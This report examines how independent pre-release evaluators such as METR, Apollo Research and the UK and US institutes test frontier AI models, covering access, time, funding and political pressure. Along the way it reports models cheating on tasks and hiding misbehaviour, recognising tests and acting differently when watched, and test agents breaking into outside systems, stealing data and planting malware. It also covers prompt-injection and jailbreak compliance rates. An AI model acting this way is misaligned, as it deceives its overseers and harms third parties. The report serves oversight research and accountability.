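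The company then gives the evaluator a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. The evaluator normally reaches it through an API, a connection that lets software send requests and receive replies while the model stays on the company's computers. Because the company is still working on the model, a newer checkpoint may arrive during the tests. The evaluator also asks the company about things it can't observe, such as how the model was trained. It then sends the company a draft of its report for review and publishes the report after the release. The company often includes a summary in its system card, the document it issues with a new model.

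METR published a dated record of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model.

| November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR received an early checkpoint |
| 5th | METR received a connection that showed the model's reasoning, and sent OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7th | METR received a newer checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answered the most important questions |
| 11th | METR learned that the checkpoint from the 7th was the final one |
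| 12th | METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests |
| 14th | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19th | METR published |

METR therefore had two days between hearing about the bug and sending its first draft. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 had been 2 hours 17 minutes. From the trend, METR projected a worst case of about 13 hours for April 2026. It judged that another six months of development posed a low risk of producing AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold or AI that can keep itself running without human help. The worst-case figure seems to have been high enough, since METR later put GPT-5.4 at about 6 hours.

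Part of that judgement relied on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence against METR's main results. Unlike the Shuttle's outside checkers, who could read the code themselves, METR could not inspect how OpenAI had trained the model.

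OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text. METR understood informally that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR (2026) repeated the warning seven months later in its report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases METR relied on OpenAI's restraint, because the contract did not protect its conclusions.

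### How long evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and the author spot-checked it. The list covers only models with a published figure, so it may not be typical. The table combines some of its entries with METR's own figures for later models.

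| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
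| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

All of these are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most serious risks. Some evaluators also tested versions that the public never used. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

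Some testers told Axios that they now get days of access where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). The disclosed figures don't show a clear decline, but a day of access probably allows less testing than it once did, because models now attempt tasks that would take a person many hours, and each attempt takes longer to run and review. Evaluators also often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so ten days of access may include much less than ten days of testing.

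### What evaluators could not conclude

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Giving none was more useful to readers than a weak favourable report, which they could have mistaken for evidence of safety.

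More time would not have solved every problem. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR said it would need to build more hard tasks to find that limit, which can't be done during a two-week test. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a small amount of information from Anthropic.

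METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Length of task | 95% confidence interval |
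|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied rather than on its own measurement of the model.

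METR planned from the start to base its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, together with background from METR's earlier work. It used its own tests as a supplement. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but METR might well not notice if Anthropic's scores were too low.

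### How a limited test becomes a reassurance

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. METR received no payment. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then edit, and signed off on the final text. METR cautioned that its work "was not meant to verify" whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment (whether the model's aims and behaviour are what its developers intend).

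In the summary that opens its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic states that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, has a similar sentence that names METR. These statements may be accurate, but a result can be consistent with a claim and still be a weak test of it. Someone who reads only the summary would miss METR's caveat.

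Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 test, METR estimated in a longer assessment that Anthropic's overall pace of progress was about double the earlier rate. This doesn't strictly contradict the system card, which concerned only AI's own contribution, but the two documents leave very different impressions. METR was equally financially independent of Anthropic both times, but the amount of information it could see had changed.

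METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, contained observations from 23 September. METR based them on API access to an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. It referred readers to the assessment for a broader view based on "much more internal information".

### Models that recognise tests

An evaluator can have plenty of time and complete freedom and still get the wrong answer if the model behaves well only during tests. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of the evaluator's runs. It misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't. The evaluator observes

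s·a + (1 − s)·b

In ordinary use, a model seldom suspects a test, so its rate of misbehaviour will be close to b, the rate when it suspects no test. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of test runs, and has a 74% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. If the model recognises every test, adding more runs won't reveal the misbehaviour.

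The formula is the same whoever employs the evaluator. A second, fully independent team helps little, because the model may recognize both teams' tests by the same signs. Software checkers can also share blind spots, but here the cause is in the model being tested.

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from an experiment described in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages in which the model reasoned about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, an ordinary test that left the reasoning unedited would have found little more than half the covert actions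 that appeared after the passages were removed.

A model can recognize a test without changing its answer. According to OpenAI, when Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model often identified the situation as a possible test but still got almost everything right.

The effect in newer models is less clear. Anthropic's staff used tools that read a model's internal state to look for runs in which it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for offering little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, which leaves readers unsure how far to discount the company's favourable results. METR raised a related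 concern about Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6, after noticing some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

Evaluators look for deliberate underperformance. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily tell when it was facing a METR task, so METR had an AI monitor and human reviewers search 81 records of the model's reasoning. They found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial, so it would probably have noticed if the model had often written out plans to underperform. It could not have detected plans that the model left out of its written reasoning. METR called its evidence on this question weak, and some of that evidence was OpenAI's assurance about how the company had trained the model.

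In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems. If a later model showed far fewer bad habits, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a conventional test before release can't establish whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

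### What white-box access adds

Many outside evaluators already have something between black-box and white-box access. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5, and METR could read Mythos 5.1's. Evaluators can then see when a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. Apollo argues for more access, saying that models also recognise tests without writing it down and will probably get better at concealing it.

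Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the model's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 0.8% of cases, while only its internal activity showed such signs in 6.5%. Another Anthropic technique, which translates internal activity into text, gave a figure of 16%. These methods measure different things, so the true rate is uncertain, but an evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most cases.

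Apollo asks companies for several kinds of access:

- The model's complete reasoning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Safety training may suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it, and a less restricted version is more likely to show it.

- Fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see what it can be made to do.

- Activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. An evaluator can search these for patterns that appear when a model recognises a test or pursues a hidden goal.

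- Steering, which means changing those numbers while the model runs. Anthropic dampened the patterns linked to recognising tests in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Steering addresses the problem most directly. It lowers s in the formula, which moves the rate the evaluator observes closer to b. The company can run the altered model on its own computers, so it needn't hand over the model's weights. Apollo also wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

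Apollo has an obvious interest in better access for evaluators, but its evidence comes largely from experiments that were impossible without that access. It is less clear how independent the results would be. If Anthropic supplies the steering tool, any flaw in it could affect the evaluator's results, which is why the National Academies wanted software checkers to test shared tools separately. An evaluator with access to the activations could build its own tool and compare the two. White-box methods are also new, and changing a model's internals may alter its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. These methods make it easier to detect when a model recognises a test and to correct for this, but they don't prove that the model is safe.

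### Why companies limit access

Companies limit outside evaluators' access mainly for reasons of security, trade secrets and speed. A version without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, and stolen weights could not be recalled. Testing can also be dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. A company has good reason to ask whether an outside evaluator could contain such a model.

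By default, OpenAI gives assessors the version of a model it plans to release. It gives them deeper access, under strict security rules, when it thinks an evaluation requires that. METR accepts part of the case for secrecy and thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details.

Security and secrecy explain limits on the kind of access much better than limits on the amount. An evaluator who has a model for ten days would learn few more secrets from twenty days or a higher usage limit. Limits on time and usage are mostly about speed and computing capacity. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround".

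The final checkpoint may not exist until shortly before release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it arrived 12 days before METR published its evaluation. An evaluator that starts earlier has more time, but the version it tests may differ from the one people will use. It could run the long experiments on an early checkpoint, then repeat a few of them on the final one.

### What the companies' own guidance covers

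OpenAI's 2026 playbook is mainly a guide to measuring models properly. It recommends that evaluators state whether a test estimates a model's abilities, checks its safeguards or compares it with other models, and that they describe the tools and computing budget. It also recommends reporting any cheating, refusals, faulty tasks or signs that the model had seen the answers before. This is sound advice, and these details would have helped readers in many of the disputes over benchmark scores.

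The playbook barely covers managerial or financial independence. It doesn't cover who should choose the evaluator, how many days a test should last or who may block publication. OpenAI shares reasoning records "where they are needed", which in practice lets OpenAI decide when they are needed. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the area where a model that recognises tests undermines the results most.

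Its request for a baseline in Codex could lead evaluators to underestimate a model. When METR tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it got an estimate of under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness. The comparison is rough because the tasks were not quite the same. But an evaluator that used only the company's tool would have judged the model far less capable than it was, and METR's technical independence prevented this.

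The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the Forum's member companies. It lists three possible jobs for outside assessors: confirming a company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Only the second requires much technical independence, and the Forum also allows a company's own staff to do it if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests.

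The Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment. But it leaves the developer to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look, and recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. That minimum is hard to set because evaluators often can't tell what information they need until they have seen some of it. The Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, and its report is a fair description of a system in which the company keeps most of the six decisions.

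### What the tests cost

OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, but METR takes no fees and relies on donors. In late 2025, METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

Outside tests can take a lot of computing. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task and reviewed 385 attempts for cheating. Those attempts would have used about 12 billion tokens if each had reached its limit, and a bug found late can mean paying for much of that computing twice. Outside testers can't run some experiments at all. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders could have repeated this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its methods and results instead. It changed the process to follow some of their advice and published its reasons for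 rejecting the rest.

Building tests may be the larger expense. METR mostly measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it, so a 20-hour task requires at least 20 hours of skilled work before any model attempts it. METR has estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every four to seven months, and the cost of timing people on the hardest tasks rises with it. EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, received a request for a cybersecurity benchmark based on serious software flaws that were not yet public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments are also buying. At those prices, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

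Qualified staff are harder to get than computing power. According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts who can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge a specialised danger remain scarce. AI companies compete with outside evaluators for these people. Anthropic, for example, offered a job to a member of the METR team assessing it. Since METR received donations in 2026, hiring and access have probably limited it more than money has. It has also placed six employees inside Anthropic, which leaves fewer to work with other companies.

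Delay is the drawback of outside testing that companies feel most. Anthropic issued system cards for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. A team that spent the recommended 20 business days on each of the last two would have spent eight of those weeks on one company. Either companies would have to slow their releases or evaluators would need enough staff to run several tests at once.

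### Does scarcity help evaluators or weaken them?

A shortage of evaluators should give them some bargaining power. A company that wants a respected outside opinion on deceptive behaviour has few evaluators to choose from, and an evaluator that has more requests than staff to handle them can turn down a bad offer. Apollo did roughly this with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had to report in its own system card that Apollo had given no formal assessment, but it released the model anyway.

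Outside evaluators can't test an unreleased model without its developer's help, while a developer can choose to publish only the results of its own tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose weights anyone can download. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited connections to this.

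METR's publishing terms have improved in some cases, but not steadily. No company had the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report that METR published in May 2026, but five weeks later METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted its assessment, but Anthropic could edit the summary on Mythos 5.2 that followed four days later. METR's right to publish varies so much between projects that its rare skills probably don't give it strong leverage.

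The scarcity of qualified evaluators seems to make it easier for them to refuse work, but it seems to do little to improve their access when they accept it. Scarcity would help them get better access if companies could not release a model without an outside test, because a refusal would then hurt the company too. But with so few qualified evaluators, such a rule would also create strong demand for less strict ones.

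## Government institutes that test AI models

Britain and the United States each run a publicly funded institute that tests frontier models. The institutes do not need fees from AI companies or private donations, and they can consult government experts in weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. But a company can still refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and the government funding the tests may have its own reasons to prefer a particular result.

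### Two institutes of very different size

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to give governments first-hand evidence about what frontier models can do. Its staff wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science of evaluation was too new for any outside test to certify a model as safe.

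The institute also described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. Worrying results lead to another week or two of testing by hand and then, if necessary, to several weeks with outside experts. The last level would take longer than most of the access periods that evaluators have disclosed. A danger that the automated tests miss never reaches the later levels, which the institute acknowledged as an open problem.

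The US institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

CAISI, the US institute, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In six months, donors to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, committed seven times CAISI's annual funding. In October 2026 the UK government promised its institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

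CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director has been CAISI's acting head since then.

In October the administration reportedly planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, two former officials said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News they feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer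 to the president could bring it more money and attention.

### Access by agreement

Both institutes rely on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models, since neither has a right to it. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST). The UK institute works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under those companies' broader agreements with the British government, and has a research partnership with Google DeepMind (AI Security Institute). Microsoft has since made agreements with both institutes (Microsoft, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*).

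In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that only selected American organisations could use the model at that point. METR, an American organisation, had the model for ten business days. UK AISI did not get equal access, despite its public funding and official status. Later testing by UK AISI could still find problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch.

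Publicly funded evaluators can also have career ties to AI companies. Geoffrey Irving joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. As at METR, such experience is useful, but an evaluator who might later want a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What companies changed after government tests

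In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI's own testing had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Selected outside testers were already looking for such flaws, according to CyberScoop, so CAISI probably contributed skill as well as additional testing.

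An outside evaluator's report of a security flaw is hard to dispute, because the company can repeat the attack and see that it works. A finding that a model might deceive its developers is much easier to dispute.

Anthropic says it gave both institutes access at several stages of development (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Government testers tried to get around early safeguards, and their findings led Anthropic to change its defences, according to eWeek. NIST also credits the tests with concrete security improvements at both companies. But these accounts come mainly from the companies and the agency that tested them, all of which benefit if the cooperation looks successful. Readers can't tell how many other findings the companies set aside.

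In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute changed its procedures afterwards (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)). The incident revealed dangerous behaviour that a more cautious test might have missed. It also supports the companies' worry that outside evaluators may not be able to contain the models they test.

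### Ministers set the priorities

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be dropping bias and discrimination as priorities. The renamed institute has since published research on how AI persuades people, so it still studies effects on society. But a government can narrow what its evaluators look for without changing any of their results.

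On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

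Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it, a transcript shows (Byrne, 2026, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also proposed that independent experts, possibly working inside AI companies, check how developers manage risk.

Officials inside a ministry could evidently deliver an alarming judgement that reached the public. But that judgement suited Burnham, who had already said in September that AI would top the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A finding that embarrassed a minister, or one about a company whose investment the minister wanted, would be a harder test.

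### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

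- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more.

- One American model cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance.

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

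- When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The government's own words support the case that this evaluation served a national rivalry. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's choice of questions also fits that purpose. It measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, but its summary mentions no similar test for American government narratives. As the statin trials showed, a sponsor can get a favorable result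 from honest measurements by choosing what to compare.

Still, the rivalry does not make the measurements wrong. CAISI needed nothing from DeepSeek to run the tests, and other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. Small differences in settings also can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%. Lutnick's conclusion goes further than the data. The tests found poor safeguards in particular models, but they did not show that foreign AI is dangerous in general, a category that for a British ministry would include American models.

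### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had stronger protections against bias. CAISI chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing results, much as pre-registration requires. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

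p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converted θ into a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

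The individual scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* vary a lot by benchmark.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges; built by CAISI) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science; public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
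| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics; public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 scored close to the American models on the public science and mathematics tests but far behind them on the first three tests. Its training data may have included more of the public questions, or those tests may be too easy to show differences between strong models.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on those CAISI chose, it was about eight months behind. Each evaluator had an interest in the result it reached. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them by their results, but it could still have started with tests on which American models tend to do well.

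The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap falls between the other two estimates, but it is only a partial check on them because it covers only cyber abilities and Britain is an American ally.

CAISI has also published results that don't favor American companies. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. In July 2026 CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese models that anyone can download (NIST (2026)). The full report adds that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did (NIST). CAISI cautioned that people who run such a model themselves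 can get around its safeguards, which limits what the jailbreak scores imply about real misuse.

Other evaluations found Chinese models improving but still behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the model the most capable from China at the time of its release in November 2025. CAISI and UK AISI tested its successor, Kimi K3, together in July 2026, before its developer had made the weights public, and found that it trailed the leading American models (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

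### Can a government judge an industry it promotes?

Governments buy AI, compete with each other over it, and want their own AI companies to succeed. CAISI has an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy, and is also the industry's main contact in the US government. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced more money for AI safety in the same package as support for British AI firms. The package also includes £100 million for a government biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to the laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). A government may find it harder to criticise companies that give it such help.

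Even a good evaluation can be politically useful to ministers. After UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited other countries' interest in the institute's work while promoting Britain's role in AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). This political benefit gives ministers a reason to fund the institute well, but also to prefer findings that attract attention.

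A government that is about to buy a model wants to know its faults, so being a customer does not always create a conflict of interest. The conflict grows once the government has bought the model, because a bad report would then embarrass the officials who approved the purchase.

CAISI looks most vulnerable in its publishing. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. By early December, NIST listed an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and new guidance for evaluators, so publication had not stopped completely. But all the 2025 and 2026 evaluations of particular models on that list focus on Chinese ones. CAISI can test those without the developer's consent when the weights are public, and it has no commercial secrets to protect and less political reason to keep quiet about them.

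The White House also did not publish the voluntary framework for testing American models that it finished in August 2026 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November it declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The best reply to these objections is that only a government can compel access. The FDA sees unfavourable drug trials because the law requires companies to submit them, and no charity could have sent inspectors into Gujarat's factories unannounced. OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced models because individual US states lack the necessary expertise and access. The company has its own interest in federal testing, since it wants a single national system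 instead of different rules in each state.

So far, this reply describes what a government could do more than what either institute does, because both still rely on voluntary agreements. Bills in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In the earlier formula, compelling companies to give access would raise d, the chance of finding a danger, but political pressure could lower r, the chance that the finding reaches the reader. If a government evaluator with full access found 80% of dangers but ministers released only half of those findings, a clean report would leave a 6.3% chance of danger, higher than the 5.5% for the outsider with limited access who could publish almost everything.

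The government would still know about the dangers its evaluator had found, and could press the company to fix them in private. That may prevent some harm, but the public couldn't tell whether the government had acted. America's car safety regulator publishes its crash test results, even though the government also buys cars. A law that gave an AI institute the power to demand models could likewise require it to publish its findings by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed. A minister would then have to break the law to suppress a report.

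## Rules for auditors that AI companies hire

Neither government institute can demand an unreleased model, and the White House has so far preferred to let companies hire their own checkers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and two pages long, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers:

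1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.

2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.

3. An outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.

4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

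The accord followed several incidents in which models under test broke into other organisations' computers. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, where a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The company's models broke into three outside companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Nobody noticed until months later, when Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. An outside auditor might have helped, because Anthropic's monitoring had failed and the third layer covers monitoring.

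### What the accord requires of the auditor

The companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" for "independent assessments" of whether their controls "are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This is a firmer promise than their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes on their behalf. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests using outside assessments "where appropriate".

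But the accord doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't set out who is qualified to be an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation. The criticism is still fair, because a company could probably keep its promise either by hiring an accounting firm to read its records or by asking METR to test its models, and readers would learn very different things from the results.

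On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

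Under this schedule, each company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check it against. The auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but it would then be judging controls it helped design, which Desai gives as an example of a conflict of interest. The board committee may also hold its first review before the auditor has any findings.

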